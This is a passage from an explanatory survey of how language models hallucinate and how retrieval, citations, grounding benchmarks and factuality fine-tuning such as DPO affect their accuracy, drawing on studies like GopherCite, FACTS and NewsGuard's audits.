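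The drop was much larger for one model than for the others. The small model Hermes3-3B went from abstaining on 60.8% of the unanswerable questions to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Search therefore harmed abstention in most of the models tested, but the harm was small in all except Hermes3-3B. On the underspecified questions, models abstained only 28% of the time without search and 22% with it. They usually picked one interpretation, such as one of the Georgias, and answered.

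When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse. Models abstained more often when the search results included a passage indicating that the answer was unknown, but a search engine will rarely find such a passage because people don't often write about things that aren't known.

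### Relevant text that doesn't contain the answer

In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) explain why retrieved passages should be judged by whether they contain enough information to answer the question, rather than by their relevance. In their example, someone asks which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number, a story that may well be a myth. A search might return a passage explaining that error 404 appears when a page has moved or the user has mistyped the address. That passage is relevant but doesn't help answer the question.

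Joren and colleagues define a question as having sufficient context if the information in the passages supports a plausible answer. If the question is where Bob was born, passages that state only that his mother was born in New York are insufficient. They become sufficient if they add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Passages that contradict each other are insufficient unless they also give a way to tell which answer fits.

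The definition doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so a system can apply it while a user waits. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages, then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task with one worked example, and it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. They then used Gemini to sort three larger sets of questions, about 1,450 in all, by whether the passages were sufficient, and marked each model's answers as correct, wrong or abstaining. In the Musique set, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient passages, even though each came with 20.

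The results on the 115 human-labelled questions show the pattern most directly.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

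Claude was wrong on 3.2% of the questions when the passages were sufficient and on 36.5% when they weren't. GPT-4o's error rate hardly changed. Better search would therefore have prevented most of Claude's errors but few of GPT-4o's. Only 52 questions had insufficient passages, and all three models date from 2024, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that models make errors both with and without sufficient passages.

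Joren and colleagues also report that models abstain less with RAG than without it. Claude's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% of questions, and Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is reasonable. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, so it makes sense for a model to decline to answer them from memory. The retrieved passages were sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions, so abstention should fall a lot once the model has them.

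Wrong answers are better evidence that insufficient passages do harm. According to Rashtchian and Juan, Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66.1% when given passages that didn't contain enough information. They attribute the increase to the model becoming more confident when it has any text on the subject. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the questions for which a search fails may be harder to begin with.

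*CLADE* (2026) tested that idea more carefully by editing the page while keeping the question the same, using 481 questions and three small models of 7 to 8 billion weights. One version of each page omitted the sentence with the answer. Another replaced the answer with its category, such as "bacterial pneumonia" in place of a specific type. Compared with no page, the first version raised abstention by 28.5 points, but the second raised it by only 14.7. In the pneumonia case, all five models examined picked a specific type, with stated confidence as high as 100%, and none abstained.

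Text on the right subject doesn't always make a model overconfident. These small models abstained more often when given a page that didn't contain the answer than when given no page. The danger seems to come from passages that almost answer the question, which search engines are good at finding. That may be why insufficient passages did much more damage in the Google study, where most of the text came from real searches or from sets built to include distracting passages.

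Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers. The larger models in the Google study still correctly answered between 35% and 62% of questions with insufficient passages, because they could combine a partial clue with stored knowledge or because they guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question.

Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right. A simple statistical formula uses both to predict the risk of error, and the system withholds the answer if that risk is too high. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10%. It did not help Gemma on Musique, where the model got so few questions right that using its confidence alone already filtered out most of the errors.

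Their attempt to train a model to abstain failed. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the passages were insufficient. On Musique, the model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after fine-tuning, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Later work on training search systems to abstain uses different methods.

### When the source and the model disagree

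A retrieved page may contradict what the model learned in training, and either can be wrong, so always preferring one over the other will sometimes fail. For example, the United States requires food labels to declare nine allergens, up from eight before sesame was added in 2023. A model trained on older text may give the number as eight, and should use the page's figure instead. But if someone has altered the page, the model should rely on its training.

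A check for sufficient context doesn't help here. The system has to apply the check without knowing the correct answer, so the definition of sufficient context includes passages that give an incorrect one, such as a false page that states its claim clearly.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test of whether small models abstain when the evidence they are given is missing or misleading. Each question came with five passages. In the misleading condition, the experimenters replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible false one. According to the summary of this work in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), explicitly telling models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. This is probably because a model can tell from reading the passages that an answer is missing, but not that a plausible answer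 is false. Some of the strategies tested also had the model answer from memory and compared that answer with the one based on the passages. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which answer to trust, and the answer from memory may be a guess if the question is about a little-known fact.

The same summary describes a 2026 benchmark by Zhang and Wu that grades evidence on five levels instead of two. They found that models answer too readily when their sources conflict. A careful person would report the disagreement, which is often the most useful thing to know.

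Claims made earlier in a conversation can also affect how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes tests in which a claim appeared in the conversation before the search results. When the claim appeared as a confident statement by the assistant, Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often on neutral evidence than it did with no earlier claim. For gpt-oss, an openly available OpenAI model, the drop was 6.7 points. When a user insisted on the claim instead, gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often. The user was asking for confirmation, though, and a reply that the model couldn't confirm the claim counted as abstention, so the increase need not mean that pressure from users makes models careful.

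### False pages and missing corrections

Search engines index whatever people publish, including pages written to deceive. In August 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The claim came from a forged news report that imitated the Romanian outlet Digi24 and used AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Euronews (2025) reports that six of the chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the claim as fact. Several linked to sites in the Pravda network, a Russian operation that creates false news sites, and these links would have reassured a user who didn't follow them.

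NewsGuard (2025) found that the ten chatbots it tested repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that, between the two tests, developers had given chatbots access to the web and the chatbots had started declining fewer questions. Either change could have raised the figure, and NewsGuard's comparison can't separate their effects. Perplexity, which is built around search, went from debunking every false claim to repeating almost half of them.

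The figures also vary between tests. NewsGuard's figure was 28% in June 2025 and again in January 2026, when its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered 11 chatbots. The January test used only ten false claims, so a different set could easily change the result by several points.

State-run media are a less clear-cut case, because an answer can cite them for what a government claims without being false. The company Forum AI found that four leading chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT and China's Global Times, in 35% of answers on foreign policy, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers.

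Even when nobody has set out to mislead a chatbot, it may find many posts repeating a false claim and no article correcting it in the first hours or days after an event. NewsGuard gave this as the reason for the poor results in June 2025, when war broke out between Israel and Iran. Full Fact (2026) put claims its fact checkers were investigating to several models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and recorded the models' mistakes before and after it published its own article.

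Some claims produced errors both times:

| False claim | Models wrong before the article | Models wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated image of Earth is a real photograph from the Artemis II mission | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| A video of a September 2025 march shows one in May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
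| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant is real | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
| An AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest is real | Grok | Grok |

Errors in the middle column fell from 12 to five. Most of the other claims that produced errors beforehand don't appear on the later list. One would expect this if models were finding the fact checks, or other reports that appeared around the same time.

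This evidence has limits. Full Fact used the companies' programming interfaces, where search may be off by default, and didn't state in its article whether search was on. Many of the claims concerned pictures and videos, so a model could fail by misjudging an image even if a correction was online. Chance also affects the results, because the same model can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. At least one new error appeared afterwards, when Grok answered that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

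A larger Full Fact project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, shows how much easier it is for chatbots to answer accurately when good sources already exist. Full Fact staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Official pages answer most of the questions, and none of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects.

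The typical failure was an outdated fact. TRT Haber reports that DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on September 15, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 a week as the allowance for asylum seekers, a rate that had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Correct information was available in both cases, but so were years of older pages, and a search that ranks passages only by subject does not favor newer ones.

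Choosing the sources in advance avoids some of this. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The models did better when given evidence that people had selected. But someone has to check a claim before its correction can be added to a curated collection, so curation helps least with falsehoods that are only a few hours old.

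## Citing sources and keeping the answer faithful to them

As Joren and colleagues showed, a model can give a wrong answer even when the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer correctly. The document and the model's stored knowledge both influence each word it writes, and the output doesn't show which one a word came from. Willison (2025) points out in *Anthropic's new Citations API* that a model with the right passages may still answer from its training data or get the details entirely wrong.

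A summary can misrepresent its source without adding outside information. Suppose a trial finds a 40% reduction in symptoms among patients over 65, and a summary leaves out the age limit. The number is right, but the trial doesn't support the summary's claim about patients in general.

Developers try to limit such errors by having the model cite the passage each statement came from, so that a reader or a second model can compare the two.

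### Quoting the source word for word

An early system of this kind was DeepMind's GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). They built it from Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. GopherCite passes the user's question unchanged to Google Search and writes up to 64 candidate answers, each based on one of the top pages. Each candidate consists of a claim, the page's title and a quotation. While the model writes the quotation, the software allows only words that continue a passage on the page, so the model can't alter or invent quotations. A smaller model then scores the candidates, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

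Software can guarantee that a quotation is exact, but not that it supports the claim. When GopherCite was asked when the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", it gave a date in March 1977 and quoted lines that contain no date. Menick and colleagues therefore paid people to compare pairs of candidate answers. The raters marked each answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers trained the scoring model on 33,242 of these pairs.

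The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported. The tests used 115 short factual questions and 121 requests for explanations, so the margins of error are about six to eight points.

| Version of GopherCite | Short questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one candidate | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning added, one candidate | 60.9% | 46.3% |
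| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 candidates | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning added, best of 64 (short questions) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Choosing among many candidates improved the results more than reinforcement learning did. On the short questions, the best version came close to the 83.5% that raters gave human reference answers. GopherCite could also use the scores to decide when to abstain. When it replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest-scoring answers, more than 90% of its remaining short answers and more than 80% of its remaining explanations were plausible and supported.

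A supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported but only 22.4% truthful. Gopher without citations was truthful 31.0% of the time, though it gave more uninformative answers. The two had about the same share of answers that were both truthful and informative, 22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher.

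GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan as support. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues explain that having to support answers with quotes makes such questions hard to answer truthfully, because there may be nothing to quote for a true answer. Few people write that Red Bull doesn't give you wings, for example. But many articles debunk the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and GopherCite answered that question correctly by quoting one.

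A short quotation is not enough to support some true statements. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require the occupations of every president. A quotation can also mislead by leaving out context, for instance that several other teams failed to reproduce the quoted study's results.

GopherCite writes its claim before the quotation, so it may choose the quotation to justify what it has already said. For long documents, Anthropic's developer documentation instead recommends asking Claude to copy out the relevant passages word for word before it starts the task. A model's earlier output becomes part of its input for each new word, so Claude can draw directly on the quotations when it writes the answer. Claude generates these quotations itself and may get them wrong, but a developer can catch altered ones by searching the document for each quotation.

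### Pointing to the source

In January 2025 Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude cite a document without copying its text. According to *Citations*, the feature's current documentation, the software first splits the document into sentences. Claude then writes its answer in pieces, each of which can cite one or more of those sentences. The software converts each reference into the exact text and its location, which is a range of characters in a plain text file or of pages in a PDF. In Anthropic's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the statement that the grass is green cites the first 20 characters. Developers can also divide the text themselves, for instance into the turns of a transcript.

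Claude can't misquote a source because the software supplies the quoted text, but it can cite a sentence that doesn't support the claim, or cite nothing. Anthropic advises developers who extract several values from a document to check that each value is present and has a citation, since the system guarantees neither. If a developer asks for output only in JSON, a structured data format, the answer may contain few citations or none. The feature also can't cite images or scanned pages without extractable text.

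OpenAI and Google both offer developers web search tools that link parts of an answer to web pages. OpenAI's tool attaches a page's title and address to a part of the answer, while Google's returns a list of pages and records which part of the answer each one supports. A reader who follows one of these links still has to find the relevant sentence on the page.

In Anthropic's internal tests, its Citations feature raised "recall accuracy" by up to 15%, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Grounds Claude Outputs with New Seamless Citations Feature*. That is a vendor's best case, and higher recall doesn't necessarily mean that more of the answers are true.

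### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany.

| Statement | Pages cited | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in March 1932. | A and B | Both pages give the date |
| Its arch spans 503 metres. | B | The page gives the length |
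| Building it took eight years. | None | None |
| It carries eight lanes of traffic. | C | The page describes only the harbour tunnel |

Citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 75%. Removing the citation of page C would raise precision to 100% without changing recall. Removing the last two statements would raise both scores to 100%, but the reader would learn less.

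Neither score measures whether the statements are true. All four are true, although two lack support. If page B gave the wrong length and the model repeated it, both scores would stay the same.

### Grading a whole answer against its document

Other tests check whether everything in an answer agrees with a document, even if the model doesn't cite it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's version, which has 1,719 tasks. Google keeps half of them private so that developers can't train models on them. Each task gives the model a request, a document and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000.

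Several language models judge each answer, which fails if it contains any claim the document doesn't support, even a true one. This favours short answers, because each extra claim might be unsupported. The judges therefore also check that the answer addresses the request. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to the financial report but useless, so it counts as inaccurate. In the first version, this check lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%.

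*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9%, GPT-5 at 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and o3 scored 36.2%. Newer models did not always do better, since GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

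These scores depend heavily on the judges. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own models' answers about 3% higher on average than other models' answers. The first version used one judge each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The second has no judge from Anthropic, so any remaining favouritism would put Claude at a disadvantage.

The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, and their published rates imply that people found 252 of these faithful and 68 unfaithful. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the unfaithful answers and failed 42 of the faithful ones, so it matched the human ratings on 76% of all answers. GPT-5 passed 22 unfaithful answers and failed 69 faithful ones, matching on 72%. A judge that passed every answer would have matched on 79% without catching any unfaithful ones.

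If the judges made mistakes at these rates on every model, a perfectly faithful model would score about 78%, and one that was never faithful would score about 42%. The rates must vary, because o3 scored less than 42%. Even so, GPT-5.2's 76.2% may be close to the highest score these judges would give any model. Large gaps between models probably reflect real differences, but the score is a poor estimate of the share of answers that are faithful.

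Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a narrower test in which models summarise articles from a private collection. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that fall below 0.5, excluding articles it declined to summarise. In May 2026 the leaderboard covered more than 100 models and over 7,700 articles, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*.

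A summary that copied two sentences from the article would be perfectly faithful, even if it omitted the main point. The results also depend on a single judge that Vectara built. Vectara has since published a second leaderboard, whose judge is given examples of errors that people marked in other summaries of the same article before it grades a new one, and its grades match people's more often. In 2025 it found hallucinations in 6.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, whereas the same model failed 30.1% of the tasks in FACTS Grounding. The two tests use different documents, requests and judges, so their rates can't be compared directly.

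### News answers

In the tests above, the model receives a suitable document, but chatbot users usually depend on the product to find the source as well. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers.

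AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Many of the answers counted in the 45% had faulty sourcing but no major factual error, so that figure is not a hallucination rate.

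Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The other three products averaged about 35%, assuming each of the four gave a quarter of the answers. All four could search the web, so the difference suggests that how a product handles its sources matters a great deal.

A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists kinds of sourcing failure, including invented links, false claims about whether a source is available, and crediting the wrong outlet for a syndicated story. A real link with the wrong claim attached takes longer to detect than an invented link, which fails as soon as someone clicks on it.

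The reviewers worked for news organisations with an interest in how chatbots use their reporting, and they had to judge for themselves which problems were significant. The products have also changed since 2025. In the full report, the EBU and BBC note improvements since an earlier BBC study but warn that the two studies' results aren't directly comparable.

### Legal research

Legal research should suit this approach, because publishers have large collections of reliable documents and lawyers expect a citation for every claim. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* quotes advertising from Casetext about "eliminating" hallucinations and from LexisNexis about "hallucination-free" legal citations.

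Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI legal research tools on questions they had registered in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the rates as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4, a general model used without a legal database.

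The legal tools did better than GPT-4 but fell well short of their publishers' claims. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The case behind the test is real, and a faithful quotation from it would support the answer, so a lawyer who checked only the quotation would miss the error. The lawyer also has to check whether later courts have overruled the case.

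The study can't show how much of the improvement came from retrieval, because the products may have used different models and instructions. Its 2024 figures also can't show how many errors the current products make. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the tools tested appear to be older versions. Newer models may well make fewer errors.

### Do citations raise trust more than accuracy?

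Critics object that a citation makes an answer look checked even if nobody has checked it. GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA give this some support. Raters accepted the evidence for most of its answers, but citations barely changed the share that were truthful and informative. In a separate comparison with human answers, raters often preferred an answer for its structure rather than its claims.

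These results don't show that the citations deceived anyone. The raters' comments suggest that they knew Red Bull doesn't give people wings and interpreted "supported" loosely. TruthfulQA also consists of questions likely to attract false answers, so it exaggerates how often a supported claim is false. Researchers could test for deception directly by showing people the same true and false answers with and without citations and measuring which answers they believed.

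The objection is strongest for readers who don't open the source, because a citation can reassure them without helping them find the error. Readers who do open it can check a claim much faster if the citation points to a specific sentence rather than a long page. But comparing an answer with its source won't reveal that the source itself is wrong, as with a forged news report or an overruled case.

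Developers can do some of this checking before the user sees the answer by having a second model compare each statement with the passage it cites. The FACTS judges' results suggest such a check would be useful but unreliable. The judges missed between a third and a half of the unfaithful answers in the human-rated set and wrongly rejected between a sixth and a quarter of the faithful ones.

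## Fine-tuning on examples and on comparisons of factual accuracy

Search and citations help a model while it is writing an answer. Fine-tuning changes the model beforehand, so it can reduce errors even when no source is available. But ordinary fine-tuning on example answers can also teach a model to make things up.

Suppose a developer pays people to write example answers, and one of them looks up a little-known botanist and writes that she was born in Leeds in 1871. If this fact was missing from the model's pretraining data, the model has no stored knowledge that leads to the answer. Training on the example may teach it where the botanist was born, but may also teach it to answer any question about an obscure botanist with a place and a year, whether or not it has learned the correct ones.

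### Learning new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it hallucinate more. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact HighlyKnown if the model always answered correctly and Unknown if it never did. MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown covered the cases in between. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested how well it answered other questions without search.

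The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than facts it already knew. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of Unknown examples it had learned. Stopping training early or removing the Unknown examples limited this increase. However, Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, openly available models from Alibaba and Meta. They trained on 8,000 facts the model knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, learned the question-and-answer format within one or two passes through the data and got 93% of the test questions right. As it began to learn the new facts, its score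 fell by about 15 points. When the researchers trained it only on facts it knew, its score stayed at about 96%, so the drop was caused by the new facts rather than by fine-tuning itself.

Most of these tests use short questions. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues built a set of biographies that separates different types of knowledge and includes reasoning tasks. They too found hallucinations after training on new facts.

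### Forgetting or a habit of guessing?

The botanist example suggests that the model learns to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant facts. Kaplan and colleagues associate this explanation with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, but think forgetting explains their results better. In their view, learning a new fact disturbs stored facts about similar things.

They tested this by teaching the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names blended from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning 10,000 blended names lowered the model's accuracy on facts it already knew by 10.3 points, while learning 10,000 codes lowered it by only 2.1. With a million new facts, the drop was 39 points for blended names and at most 4 for codes. If a habit of guessing were the cause, the codes should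 have done about as much harm, because they also taught the model to state things it hadn't known. The result also counts against the idea that new facts use up the model's storage.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simple mathematical model of memory. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" as an answer for other places, in proportion to how much their internal representations overlap with Bergadena's. Milan overlaps a lot, so "Greece" may overtake "Italy". The expected damage grows with

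number of new facts × their average squared overlap with the stored fact

This is why a million codes can do less harm than 10,000 blended names. The formula predicts which sets of facts will do more harm, but not exactly how much.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the model also learns to guess, because it includes only questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. Guessing would do the most harm on questions the model could never answer, where it should abstain. Dang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that when fine-tuned models are asked questions they can't answer, they imitate the replies given for unknown facts in the training data. A model may therefore forget some facts and also become more likely to invent others.

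Kaplan and colleagues tried two ways to limit forgetting. One was to update only the model's attention layers, the parts that combine information from different words, and freeze the feed-forward layers, where much factual knowledge seems to be stored. The other was self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on facts it knew, saved a frozen copy, and continued on the full set with an extra penalty:

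total loss = error on the training answers + λ × distance from the frozen copy's predictions

Here λ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the penalty counts.

| Training method | New facts learned | Previously known facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of standard | About 91% |

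Updating only the attention layers suits a developer who wants to teach the model a format or tone. If the model also needs to learn new facts, self-distillation is more suitable.

The harm was smaller with more realistic data. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, its accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below its starting level and 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any of the runs. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above the starting level, and a language-model judge rated the answers slightly better than those from standard fine-tuning.

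### Writing examples from what the model knows

A developer can also avoid training answers that contain facts unfamiliar to the model. This sometimes means choosing less accurate answers over more accurate ones, as Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* when they trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies. Wikipedia supported 39.1% of the claims the pretrained model made from memory and 55.4% of those it made with retrieved passages. Fine-tuning on the more accurate biographies, written with retrieval, left the model slightly less accurate from memory (35.7%) than fine-tuning on those it had written without retrieval (37.9%).

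Meta describes a way to find out what a model knows in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on a family of openly available models. The company says that training after the pretraining stage should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, and it cites Gekhman and colleagues in support. Its procedure has six steps:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the passage.
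3. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times.
4. Have Llama 3 grade each answer for correctness, using the passage as a reference.
5. Have it grade how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a reply that declines the question.

The passage comes from text the model trained on, but the model may not be able to recall the fact, so the third step is needed. For example, a passage may give the year a small museum opened. If Llama 3 names a year every time it is asked and is always wrong, the new training example will teach it to decline to answer that question. An occasional mistake doesn't have this effect.

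The procedure can still train the model wrongly if the passage is false or if Llama 3 grades the answers badly. Meta acknowledges that pretraining data is sometimes wrong, and it also collected a limited amount of labelled data on sensitive topics where false statements are common. It describes these steps but does not measure how much they reduced errors. The steps are still evidence of what a developer did to a released model, whereas *FLAME* reports an experiment. Some of the *FLAME* researchers did work at Meta.

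Lin and colleagues extended their method from biographies to general requests. They used a model to identify which requests needed a factual answer. For those that did, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", they trained on answers sampled from the pretrained model. For the others, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, they kept the answers people had written. In tests on biographies, the resulting 70-billion-weight model made 19.5 false claims per answer, down from 26.8 when people wrote all the training answers. True claims fell only slightly, from 21.1 to 19.9.

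### Making pairs of answers

Imitation gives the model an answer to copy but doesn't directly show it what to avoid. Preference training does this by including a worse answer in each pair. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) created such pairs without human labels.

They sampled several answers to each request, used GPT-3.5 to split each answer into claims, and scored the claims in one of two ways. The reference-based method, FActScore, checks claims against Wikipedia.

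The other method needed no reference. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a language model answered it 20 times. If 16 of the answers were "cello", the claim scored 80%. The wording of the question mattered because a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might answer "basketball", which would lower the score even if it knew the instrument. The full answer's score was the average of its claims' scores.

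Tian and colleagues compared every pair of answers to the same request, marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, and dropped ties. Ten answers give up to 45 pairs, so the 296 biography requests in their training set could produce more than 13,000 pairs.

The reference-free method relies on models being more consistent when they are right. This is often true, but a misconception that a model repeats in all 20 answers gets a perfect score.

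### Direct preference optimisation

Tian and colleagues trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Earlier methods first trained a separate model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that scored well. DPO adjusts the language model directly on a fixed set of pairs. For each pair, it reduces this loss:

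loss = −log σ(β × (log C − log R))

C is the preferred answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under a frozen copy made before training. If C is 2, the preferred answer has become twice as likely. R is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy.

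Before training, C and R are both 1, so the expression inside σ is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1, and training makes the accurate biography twice as likely and the inaccurate one half as likely. C divided by R is now 4, σ is 0.8, and the loss has fallen to 0.22. Further changes of the same size reduce the loss by less each time, so training pushes the model less strongly. If β were 0.1, C would have to be about a million times R to reach the same loss, which allows the model to change far more.

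Training with this formula makes whatever distinguishes the preferred answers more likely. The formula contains no measure of truth, so whether the model becomes more truthful depends on how the developer chooses the pairs. Training can also reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls further.

### Results for biographies and medical questions

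The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per answer in Tian and colleagues' tests with Llama 2 7B. The supervised version was trained only to imitate example answers. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's own chatbot version, trained on human preferences.

| Version | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical: right | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
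| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Pairs scored by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

After training on Wikipedia-scored pairs, the share of the model's claims that were wrong was 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers. The model also made fewer false claims and more true ones than the supervised version, so it didn't improve just by writing less. Training on consistency scores reduced errors in biographies nearly as well, but those biographies contained about a third fewer true claims.

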